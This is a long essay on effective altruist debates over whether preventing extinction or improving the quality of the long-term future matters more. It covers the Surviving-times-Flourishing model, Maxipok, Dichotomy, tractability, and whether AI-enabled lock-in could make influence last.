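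For engineered pandemics, the correlation depends on who would release the virus. If it escaped from a government's weapons programme, the correlation would be much like the one for war. An attack by one person in eight billion would show little about how the rest will run the future. One commenter on Trammell's post summarised Pinker's argument that very few people want to cause mass harm, since one person with a car could easily kill dozens and this rarely happens. Another commenter argued that if a defence stops a bioterrorist who would have killed everyone, people who are able and willing to do such a thing evidently exist, and they may try again with another technology. Broad defences would then be better than ones designed for today's biology. The risk of these later attacks also lowers the value of the rescue, but a model of continuing risk may already include it.

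*Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* raises a separate reason to distinguish between dangers: the value of preventing extinction depends on how we would go extinct. If a successor species were more likely to evolve after a virus that killed only humans than after a large enough asteroid impact, saving humanity from the virus would gain less, even if the two rescued worlds were equally well run.

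AI is the hardest case because a takeover could have several causes. If companies would have lost control of AI because they were racing each other and governments did nothing, the rescued world is probably badly run in other ways. If they would have lost control because the technical problem is extremely hard, even a careful world might have needed rescuing, and the discount should be small. Christiano linked these causes in an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, saying that an incompetent society is more likely both to fail at the technical problem and to fail to coordinate on avoiding disaster.

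One of Trammell's commenters guessed that careful analysis would shift effort from nuclear war towards AI. He also expected it to count against AI methods that might produce "almost aligned" systems, since a future run by such a system could be worse than an empty one. But he doubted the analysis was worth more than a few days' study, because it would soon run into questions such as whether a society recovering from near-extinction would be better or worse than ours. A later reviewer of the post had often used the reasoning but wasn't sure it had ever led him to a useful conclusion.

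That scepticism is fair for AI, where even the direction of the correction is uncertain, but less so for asteroids and war. Even without a precise model, it is clear that a narrowly avoided war is a worse sign about a civilisation than a narrowly avoided asteroid. A donor who thinks asteroid defence and war prevention are otherwise equal therefore has a reason to choose asteroid defence.

### Robust and fragile worlds

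A rescue is also worth less if many other problems remain. In the same interview, Christiano argued that few problems can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because if many did, almost no value would be left. If a hundred separate problems each removed a tenth of the remaining value, 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the original value would be left, or about one part in 38,000.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarised the argument in his *Alignment Newsletter*, and a reader asked why we should assume that the future has much value left. A comment on the newsletter gave an answer that another participant called "Paul's argument", and Shah added a link to the comment in his summary. The comment distinguishes "fragile" worlds, which have a hundred such problems, from "robust" worlds, which have none. If the two kinds are equally likely, robust worlds hold 99.997% of the expected value.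 Each of the hundred problems then has a 50% chance of being real but lowers the expected value of the future by only about 0.0003%.

Solving one problem in a fragile world, with the other 99 unsolved, adds about three millionths of the future's full value. Solving a problem of the same size in a world that has no others adds a tenth, about 34,000 times as much. Someone who can't tell which world they are in should therefore plan mostly for the world where their problem is one of only a few.

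However, as one participant replied, if robust worlds turn out well whatever anyone does, effort achieves nothing there and should all go to the fragile ones. Effort achieves the most in a world that has a lot to lose and a problem people can still solve.

Another difficulty is that a group's work on one risk is worth more if it has good reason to expect other groups to succeed on theirs. In the comments on Shah's newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader imagined several "death stars", each of which would remove 90% of the Earth's remaining value. Three of them would reduce a value of 100 to 0.1. Destroying one would raise it only to 1, but destroying all three would restore it to 100. Another reader compared this to the O-ring theory in economics, in which workers must do every task well for any of the work to be valuable. That reader concluded that separate groups should work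 on AI, biological risks and nuclear war, because success at one may be worth little without the others.

Several participants objected that the argument about robust worlds sounded more reassuring than it was. One gave the example of falling from a 90-storey building. Almost all of your expected utility lies in the cases where there is a net below, but you will still almost certainly die. Another asked that summaries of Christiano's views make clear that he was using "value-conditioned probabilities", probabilities weighted by how much value each world holds. Someone else objected to calling these probabilities at all.

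That last objection is right. The 99.997%, like the 44% in tlevin's table, is a weight for choosing what to work on. Someone who uses it should still say there is a 50% chance that the world is fragile.

The same distinction applies to Christiano's own estimate of the danger from AI. He said his 10% meant that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation, and that he had made the number up. That is a share of expected value, so it can't be compared directly with Ord's one in ten, which is the chance of a catastrophe. Christiano guessed that a thousand people could together halve the 10% loss, which works out to about one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value per person. Because more valuable worlds already count for more in that figure, dividing it by five for the selection effect would apply the same correction twice.

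## Whether a better future outweighs a safer one

The selection effect lowers the value of a rescue that mostly saves badly run worlds, but it does not show whether improving how the world is run would do more good. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell compare the two kinds of work using a model that splits the value of the future into Surviving and Flourishing.

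### Surviving times Flourishing

The model measures value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. "Surviving" means reaching 2100 without an event that guarantees a future worth almost nothing, which MacAskill and Trammell take to be within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. The expected value of the future is

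P(survive) × E(value if we survive) + P(don't survive) × E(value if we don't)

The part after the plus sign is close to zero by definition, so it drops out. A civilisation that gets through this century must also survive later ones to achieve most of its potential. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nothing we do now changes the chance of that. It then shrinks the value of every option by the same proportion, so it can drop out too when the aim is only to compare options. This leaves

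relative value of the future ≈ S × F

where S is the chance of surviving this century, and F is the expected share of the best feasible value if civilisation survives this century and the later ones.

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. MacAskill describes these as close to his own views in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). A 1% cut in the risk of not surviving takes that risk from 20% to 19.8%, which is worth 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002. A 1% cut in the shortfall of Flourishing takes the shortfall from 90% to 89.1%, which is worth 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072, or 36 times as much. In general,

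ratio = S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

The top four rows of the table are Forethought's examples, and the others apply the same formula to worlds where catastrophe is more likely.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Value of a 1% cut in the shortfall of Flourishing, relative to a 1% cut in the risk of not surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
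| 10% | 50% | 0.1 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. It shrinks as catastrophe becomes more likely, because there is more risk to remove and less chance that a civilisation will survive to benefit from improvements. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) brought together people with very different views on this. One guest, Greg Colbourn, a donor who supports a global moratorium on advanced AI, thought that without a moratorium there was about a 90% chance of AI wiping out the biosphere this century. On that view S is at most about 10%, and Flourishing has more at stake only if F is even lower. MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the high end of their range and settle on a ratio of around 100.

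The ratios also depend on comparing projects that solve the same percentage of each problem, even though the problems differ in size. With S at 80% and F at 10%, adding a percentage point to F would be 8 times better than adding one to S, rather than 36 times. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the whole 20% risk. But the model shows how far S and F fall short without showing how quickly work could raise them. A student who scores 80% in French and 10% in Greek may still gain more marks from an hour of French.

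One reason to expect a low F is that a near-best future may need many things to go right. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, so doing badly on any one of them loses most of the value. A civilisation that scored 80% on each of ten factors would achieve only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. Raising one score to 100% would increase the total by a quarter, to about 13%, which is worth as much as removing a 20% risk of catastrophe. But a single factor might be as broad as how a civilisation treats its digital minds, and no one knows how to get that entirely right.

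The possibility of aliens slightly strengthens the case for improving the future over preventing extinction. MacAskill and Trammell think there is about an even chance that another civilisation would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If aliens would use half of the resources that we would have used, split them evenly with us when we met, and use them as well as we do, a quarter of the value of our expected future would replace value that they would have created. A future worth 10 would then add 7.5 to the universe. The difference in value between our expected future and the best one would still be 90, so the ratio would rise from 36 to 48.

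### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that uses only S. Under this rule, someone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi argued in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their longer essay *Beyond Existential Risk*, that following the rule can make the future worse.

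Their example is a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but lower the value of the future by 5%. Under Maxipok, this government is the better choice, because only the existential impact (a gain of 1 point) counts and the trajectory impact (a loss of 5) does not.

In the S × F model, the government is worth having only if the rise in S makes up for the fall in F. To offset a 5% loss in F, S must become about 5.3% larger. If S starts at 80%, it must rise by 4.2 percentage points. If it starts at 40%, a rise of 2.1 points is enough, and if it starts at 99%, even raising it to 100% is not enough. Two people who agree about how bad the government would be can therefore disagree about whether to support it, because one of them thinks the world is in more danger from other causes.

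A commenter on *Against Maxipok* complained that MacAskill and Assadi were treating Maxipok as a claim that could be false, when Bostrom himself had called it "at best" a rule of thumb. The commenter thought people should judge such a rule by how often it gives good answers, compared with other rules they might realistically follow. One invented government shows that Maxipok can fail, as any simple rule can. The commenter also noted that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other priorities without arguing directly that pursuing them would do more good on average.

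MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists look for "grand challenges", events where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This covers the cases that Maxipok misses, but it is harder to apply. A government can ask whether funding vaccine factories would make a deadly pandemic less likely, but to apply the 0.1% test to a law about digital minds, it would need some idea of how such minds will live in a million years. Another commenter pointed out that Maxipok is easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should shape its future.

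### Whether futures are all or nothing

Maxipok would nearly always give the right answer if all surviving civilisations ended up about equally good. The assumption behind this, which MacAskill and Assadi call "Dichotomy", is that the future is almost certain to be either nearly worthless or close to some very high value, and that no action can produce anything in between.

Dichotomy matters because the same average value can support opposite priorities. An average of 8% of the best possible future could come from an 80% chance of a future worth 10%, or from an 8% chance of a near-perfect future and a 92% chance of almost nothing. Improving surviving civilisations could do a great deal of good in the first case, but in the second they are near-perfect, so nearly all the possible gain comes from making survival more likely.

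Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they came close to the best possible one. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity pulling in any object that comes near enough. On this view, a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%. In their main reply, they imagine an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might work out what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

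Another argument for convergence is economic. Satisfying one person's selfish wants would take only a small share of a galaxy's resources, so someone who owned a galaxy could satisfy all of them and have nearly everything left. Even someone with only a weak wish to do good might then use the rest for that. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish wants have no limit. A person may want to live as long as possible, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Other people may use their galaxies for what they wrongly believe is good, such as endless temples to their god.

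A commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had dismissed convergence too quickly. People who want to do whatever is right, even if it differs from what they now believe, should move closer together as they share evidence and arguments, while people who simply want to help cows or chickens have no such reason to converge. This is a good reply to the example of the temples, since their builders might listen, but it doesn't apply to a dictator who refuses to. Even well-meaning people could all converge on a mistake.

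Another way to defend Dichotomy is to put an upper limit on value. Most people would call a future close to ideal if a hundred billion people lived free and very happy lives, on Earth or beyond it, with no war and almost no suffering. Yet that future would use only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10²² star systems we might reach. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said it would seem wrong to give up a similar utopia for a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If value grew in proportion to size, the gamble would have twice the expected value of the utopia given up.

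MacAskill and Assadi reply that a low limit on how good the future can be does not imply a limit on how bad it can be. Ten times as many people in torment seems far worse, and perhaps ten times worse. If one happy solar system were close to the best possible outcome, a universe full of suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as that utopia was good. Even a tiny chance of such a universe would then make human survival bad in expectation, and Maxipok would be the wrong rule for a different reason. One commenter doubted that the future would contain many lives not worth living, because people could choose to end them. That may be true of free people, but farm animals have no such choice, and a participant in the 2025 forum debate feared that we might treat digital minds the same way.

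The symposium didn't produce a view of value that everyone could accept. MacAskill said that theories on which extra value gradually counts for less are "really problematic" too, and that he had no positive view he was excited about. A ceiling on value therefore remains possible, which weakens his argument for Flourishing. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of a ceiling, and that a surviving civilisation would come near it, can't use an F of 10% without qualification.

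The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi consider a version in which the best use creates over a thousand times as much value as other uses typically do. If happiness is all that matters, for example, the best use might be the kind of computer that produces the most happiness per unit of energy, and a civilisation that didn't build it would lose nearly all the value it could have created.

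The evidence is mixed on whether the best possible experiences are far better than the best ones people have now. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the senses respond less and less to each increase in light or sound, and pleasure may work similarly. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably take the guaranteed years, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. But evolution didn't shape humans for extreme happiness, so we may be bad at imagining it. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open.

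They argue that Dichotomy could be false even if the best uses were that much better, because different groups may control different parts of space. If groups committed to the best use held 30% of the resources, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. People could improve the future by increasing that share, without changing the risk of catastrophe.

One commenter thought that dividing space among a vast number of groups would support Dichotomy instead, because good and bad territories would average out. Suppose each group has an independent 10% chance of choosing the best use. With ten equal groups, the share of resources put to the best use would typically differ from 10% by about nine percentage points. With ten thousand, the typical difference would be about a third of a point, so every surviving future would be worth almost the same. The result would be predictable, but people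 could still influence it. A change in education or law before the groups separated might raise each group's chance from 10% to 11%, making the future about a tenth better.

MacAskill and Assadi add that we don't know which of these pictures is right. Averaging a distribution with two sharp peaks and several flatter ones still leaves a substantial probability of middling futures. This is persuasive unless the best futures are far better in the cases where Dichotomy holds, since those cases would then dominate the average.

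The first commenter on *Against Maxipok* offered a weaker and more plausible version of Dichotomy. It holds that *most* events which permanently turn civilisation away from the best path leave it less than a tenth as good as it would have been. Losses that large count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok already covers them. The world government, with its permanent loss of 5%, would be a rare exception. To refute this version, MacAskill and Assadi would have to show that mild permanent losses are common, which an example with invented numbers can't do.

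### Whether anyone can improve the future

Effective altruists often compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem, neglectedness is the percentage an extra dollar adds to existing efforts, and tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Multiplying the three gives the good done per dollar.

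MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times as neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. Taken literally, these figures imply that work on Flourishing is between 10 and 1,000 times better per dollar. They conclude only that it is at least comparable to work on Surviving, and MacAskill writes that he isn't confident it is the higher priority. His caution seems wiser than taking the figures literally. He calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and a problem that nobody knows how to solve could be a thousand times less tractable, not just a hundred.

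The argument that improving the future is more neglected than preventing extinction rests partly on how much people want to avoid dying. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth over $3 trillion to Americans alone. MacAskill doesn't expect them to spend that much, but he thinks clear signs of danger would lead them to spend some of it. He sees almost no comparable demand for goals such as putting distant star systems to good use.

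Two people in the symposium objected to the dollar figure. Christopher Clay noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and Tremlett said that agencies designed the figure for much smaller choices. They are right that the figure can't predict spending, but the claim that people care more about their own deaths than about distant galaxies hardly depends on it.

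The number of people working on Flourishing is harder to establish. *The case for trying to make good futures better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on near-best futures, but grants that other work, such as campaigns for justice, often helps too. In the forum debate, a voter responded to a similar claim by saying that nearly all political movements try to steer humanity in a better direction. Another person answered that those movements assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years, and that few people have thought about what to do once AI is everywhere. The size of the field therefore depends on whether it includes everyone who defends democracy or only the few people planning for a transformed world.

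The case for Surviving is strongest on tractability, partly because one actor can do a lot alone. A foundation can stockpile masks, build bunkers or pay for lamps that kill airborne viruses with ultraviolet light, and a company can invest in making its own AI systems safe. Rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of other planets, however, need agreement between governments, and some people will have reasons to oppose them. If digital minds deserve protection, for instance, the companies and consumers who benefit from their unpaid work may not want to grant it.

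Time is also short. AI safety took many years to become a field with jobs and research programmes, and MacAskill and Trammell think the new areas look better if AGI is at least three years away. Questions about distant planets may not come up until AI can do much of the research, which would make a lot of early work unnecessary. MacAskill and Trammell accept that this greatly reduces the expected value of early work, but think the work could be worth doing even after losing 90% of its value. They suggest starting with smaller versions of later problems. For example, governments will soon have to decide who owns metals mined from asteroids, and those rules may set a precedent for planets.

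MacAskill's main reason for optimism is that AI safety and biosecurity also looked hopeless a decade ago. He was sceptical himself, but dozens of organisations now do good work in both areas. This shows that people in a neglected field can learn to use money and talent. It is much harder to tell whether the risks have fallen. The comparison also includes only two fields that grew, and a fair test would include fields that people founded and then abandoned.

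In *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, the forum user Davidmanheim (2025) argued that people know the main ways humanity could die out and at least some ways to make them less likely. By contrast, there is no single way to control how good the future will be. Society is so complex that most attempts to improve the distant future might help in some scenarios and do harm in others, with unknown odds. In the replies, NickLaing listed reforms that did improve the world, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the ban on poison gas. He noted that most of them came through campaigns for specific changes to the laws and customs of the time. These reforms are good evidence that people can improve society on purpose, but weaker evidence that anyone can aim at a result thousands of years away.

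Tyler John, a philanthropic adviser and a guest in the symposium, thought AI would remove this obstacle. If people could build very powerful AI systems with stable, well-understood goals, those goals would largely determine what happened next. Davidmanheim answered that AI safety researchers are already trying to do this, and that most people regard it as closer to preventing catastrophe. On this view, the most promising way to shape the distant future depends on solving the main safety problem first. Davidmanheim's answer also leaves open which goals to give such a system, which is what someone working on Flourishing would want to know.

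It can also be unclear which safety work would reduce risk. A reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that some people want to make AI safer by stopping development, while others want careful companies to keep going so that reckless ones don't get ahead. Experts disagree about which plan is better. So the claim that people know how to make the world safer is truer of pandemics than of AI, which many longtermists consider the greater danger.

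### The danger of aiming at utopia

People who try to build an ideal society may do great harm on the way. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can find its own way to a very good future. It would probably have little existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions.

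John was more cynical in the symposium, describing attempts to change the long-run future as, roughly, long-term power grabs by people with particular values. This is a fair warning even for viatopia, because someone has to decide which moral views deserve room and which ways of making decisions count as careful. But his description fits a plan to give an AI its designers' values much better than it fits a law that stops any one group from controlling all the advanced AI, because the law leaves more people with power.

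In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader named Rafael asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future when they will probably miss it. He preferred to think of society as a ship at sea, which its crew can keep improving without heading for a particular island. He also cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. Moorhouse, who wrote two of the Better Futures essays with MacAskill, agreed that people shouldn't do whatever makes a great future most likely, because that might mean giving all power to one group and hoping it chose well. He hoped that aiming high and improving things step by step would mostly lead to the same actions, since both count against concentrating power.

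Gaus's point is most serious where the two aims conflict. Suppose a country could give its AI systems firm legal rights now, or wait twenty years until people understood those systems better. Granting rights early might prevent a great deal of suffering but also commit society to a bad definition of a person. Someone making local improvements would grant the rights now, while someone hoping for a near-best future might wait.

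### The 2025 forum debate

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on whether to focus on preventing extinction or improving the future. In *Discussion Thread*, several of those who favoured preventing extinction did so because they saw no good way to improve the future. One thought improving the future was probably more important but much less tractable. Another observed that visions of the future which seemed harmless a century ago would look bad today, and was uncomfortable about shaping the future beyond making sure there was one.

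Some voters on the other side doubted that survival was good by default. They pointed to the treatment of farm animals, or thought that preventing suffering mattered more than creating happiness. Michael St Jules, a researcher and another symposium guest, gave a reason that doesn't require pessimism. He sees no value in creating happy people for their own sake, but he wants things to go well for anyone who will exist. On that view, preventing extinction helps the billions who would otherwise die, while improving the future could help an astronomical number of people and digital minds.

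Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the question, which referred to "our" extinction. The organisers defined "our" as all intelligent life from Earth, which could include AI. Cotton-Barratt therefore counted most work on AI risk as improving the future, because he thought an AI takeover would usually leave some intelligence behind. Another voter ignored the definition because they found it too far from the ordinary meaning. Tremlett said that a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value should count as extinction. Someone objected that voters would then have to settle what has moral value before they could vote.

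The ratio depends heavily on whether valueless AI takeovers count as survival. Suppose that, of a 20% risk of catastrophe, 16 points come from AI takeovers that leave a lasting but worthless machine civilisation. If those takeovers count as survival, S rises from 80% to 96% and F falls from 10% to about 8%. The ratio then rises from 36 to 264, although nothing about the world has changed. Reducing most of that 16-point risk would still require ordinary AI safety research. MacAskill and Trammell count valueless AI takeovers as failures to survive, so their figure of 36 doesn't depend on this relabelling.

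The forum user jackva thought the whole debate was a mistake. He argued that few projects clearly favour one goal over the other, and that publicly weighing extinction against other losses could put off people who would gladly help to prevent disasters. His first point holds for much of AI policy. A law requiring companies to test their systems before release could prevent a deadly accident and also make it harder for a few people to seize power. But some projects mainly serve one goal. A bunker stocked for a pandemic would do little to make the future better run, and research on the legal rights of digital minds would do little to stop a virus, so a foundation choosing between those two grants has to weigh one goal against the other.

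## Whether influence on a transformed future lasts

A law on the rights of digital minds does long-run good only if it still makes a difference long after it is passed. Few laws have lasted more than a few centuries. The main reason for treating extinction as a special case is therefore wash-out, the fading of an action's effects over time.

### Why extinction looks different

In her May 2026 post, Hutchinson argued that extinction is permanent, whereas it seems extremely hard to predictably affect anything else about the distant future. Longtermists use "lock-in" for an event after which values, institutions or power stay fixed for a very long time, and she considers extinction a clear example.

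Research on forecasting gives her some support. Tarsney's 2023 paper *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* cites Philip Tetlock's finding that, over periods of up to five years, experts' political forecasts got closer to chance the further ahead they looked, though they stayed better than chance. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead. He adds that making something last isn't hard in itself, but finding a lasting effect that matters is. Anyone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, for example, can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years.

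Extinction may also be less permanent than it looks, because another species or aliens might eventually take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that if these replacements did as well as we would, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears.

The argument from wash-out also has an awkward implication for AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if only the survival of civilisation has lasting effects, longtermists should maximise the chance that some civilisation from Earth survives. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, so longtermists would have no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover. Most of them do want to prevent it, because they expect an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. But that is a judgement about the quality of the distant future, and it is hard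 to see why it would be the only one people could make.

### A model of fading effects

In Tarsney's model, which Thorstad later reworked with slower space settlement, someone can spend $1 million on either global health or pandemic research. The global health spending would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The pandemic research would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in our part of the universe 1,000 years from now. The model counts only those benefits of the research that come after that date.

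The research stops making a difference when what Tarsney calls a nullifying event occurs. A later war might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, a new species might have built a civilisation anyway. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of one in 100,000 per year, the research has a 37% chance of still mattering after 100,000 years, but only about a 0.005% chance after a million. The expected gain is

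p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × number of stars settled by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance of survival, and the integral adds up the value of all later years until the last stars burn out.

| Quantity | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|
| Extra chance of survival from $1 million (p) | 2 in 100 trillion |
| Value on Earth | 6 billion years of healthy life per year |
| Value at each settled star | 300 million years of healthy life per year |
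| Start of settlement | 1,000 years from now |
| Speed of settlement | a tenth of the speed of light |
| Last stars burn out | in 100 trillion years |

These values are mostly cautious. For p, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, and he credits the $1 million with the share of that labour it would buy. This is cautious because the first efforts would probably achieve much more than the average.

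The next table gives his results as multiples of the good that the global health spending would do.

| Nullifying events per year | If humanity settles space | If it stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |

If humanity settles space, the research is the better choice when the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 per year. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate has to be below about 1 in 83 million per year, and Tarsney thinks the chance of another intelligent species evolving could alone exceed that. The second threshold depends heavily on his cautious assumptions. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to support a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the research would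 be the better choice at a rate of 0.6% per year.

The middle column rises steeply because a longer-lasting effect also reaches more stars. If the effect lasts ten times as long, settlers travel ten times as far in every direction and reach up to a thousand times as many stars, so the total gain can be ten thousand times larger.

Tarsney thinks this favours preventing extinction over reforming institutions or values. A reform is relatively easy to undo, and if it fails now, someone may achieve it later anyway. Commenting on Hutchinson's post, Vasco Grilo gave the example of a European ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban is permanent, a campaigner who helped to pass it may have brought it forward by only three to ten years, in which case the campaign's benefit is just those extra years of the ban.

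The table shows how much this could matter. Suppose nullifying events occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year for survival and 1 in 1,000 for a new institution. If the two were otherwise equally valuable and equally easy to bring about, survival would be worth about a hundred million times as much. But if the institution had a 1% chance of lasting as well as survival does, its expected value would rise to 1% of survival's. The 99% chance that it lasts only about 1,000 years would add practically nothing. The usual lifetime of institutions therefore matters much less than the chance that some could become permanent.

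### How a transformed world could fix its institutions

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. For one of its two main mechanisms, it draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how advanced AI could preserve a set of goals. They define lock-in as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out, so a society can keep changing after a lock-in as long as far fewer outcomes remain likely.

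In the method MacAskill's Forethought essay describes, a world government writes a constitution and trains an AI system to understand and enforce it. It then gives that system control of the police and the army, or builds every military robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the system in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As newer versions learn and change, the original checks that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

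A single country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI systems. All of this depends on giving an AI exactly the intended goal, which no one can yet do reliably. If the original AI's interpretation of the constitution is wrong, its checks will preserve the error.

Death has been another limit on power. Hutchinson notes that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and that AI might make immortality possible, perhaps by copying a person's mind onto a computer. MacAskill imagines Stalin doing this in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler might not need to watch the population, because most future minds will probably be artificial and their makers could design them to be loyal. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot,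 for example, might remove his own ability to doubt.

A world government would have no foreign rivals, and it would face fewer surprises once science had discovered nearly everything. But before then, AI may produce an unusually rapid series of inventions. Hutchinson points out that new technology has often shifted the balance of power and undone what people did earlier, so a regime that looks permanent at the start of the transformation might not survive it.

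MacAskill argues that a short period of control can lead to a longer one. Suppose a government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10%, the government has a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the government has an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

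MacAskill grants that history has been in constant flux, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in one slot. The comparison gives good reason to think that change could stop, but little reason to think that anyone can choose where, since a player who nudges the wheel early cannot know which slot the ball will reach. He also suggests that the founders of the United States may have shaped the far future, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds its liberal values into AI-enforced institutions. Even if that happens, they could not have foreseen it in 1787. The case for trying to steer the future is stronger for people who act shortly before a lock-in and can see the choices.

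MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will happen. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Most of the variance would therefore remain after this century.

### If survival can last, so can values

Ben Millwood, replying to Hutchinson, argued that ideas and social structures may have the same chance of lasting as the human species. Preventing extinction now has an enormous long-run effect only if the time of perils ends, and most people who expect it to end appeal to space settlement, because a disaster can't easily spread between distant stars. But a conquering army or a new ideology might not spread easily between them either. Millwood accepted that someone could still reasonably think that survival, and nothing else, is likely to become permanent.

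His argument is even stronger when safety depends on law instead of distance. One reason Shulman expected a very safe future was that AI could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Such a ban would itself be a permanent institution, so people who count on it to protect humanity can't also claim that every institution fades.

Space settlement, however, protects survival better than it protects values. Civilisation continues if even one settlement survives, and the survivors can resettle the worlds where everyone died. Suppose 1,000 star systems share a constitution, and each has a 1% chance per century of abandoning it for good. After 10,000 years, about 37% of the systems would still have it, and after 100,000 years, probably none would. If each system instead had a 1% chance per century of losing all its people, and neighbours resettled it within a century or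 two, nearly all the systems would be inhabited at any time.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a group could probably defend its star system even against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to cross light years and hit precise targets, while the defender could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first division of space might last indefinitely. But the first settlers' descendants might own the same stars for a million years and share none of the settlers' values, because neighbours who can't conquer a system also can't force it to restore a constitution it has abandoned.

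A commenter made a similar objection in a discussion of MacAskill's essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*. The commenter thought one culture could gain a lasting lead within a single star system, but that systems too far apart for regular contact would diverge. AI enforcement is the best reply, since a star system with its own copy of the original AI doesn't need contact with the others to keep the same values. Millwood's symmetry nearly holds if AI can keep values steady for millions of years, but if each generation has to pass them on, survival keeps a large advantage.

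### Later and faster probes

Another commenter, OscarD, told Hutchinson that the first journeys to other galaxies seemed likely to cause a lock-in, because bad values among the early settlers could make the whole future bad. She replied that people would probably send probes early, and that better ones would later overtake them. Kennedy published a scenario of this kind in 2006, which started a debate over whether to postpone the first launches. *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations* describes both the scenario and the debate.

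Overtaking becomes harder as probes get faster. Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) reports a calculation by a scientist named Heller that, above a certain speed, a probe is no longer at risk of being overtaken by one launched later. The speed of light also limits overtaking. A probe travelling at a tenth of that speed takes 10,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light years away, so a much faster one could leave thousands of years later and still arrive first. At 99% of the speed of light, the first probe takes about 1,010 years, and a head start of just over ten years guarantees that it arrives first.

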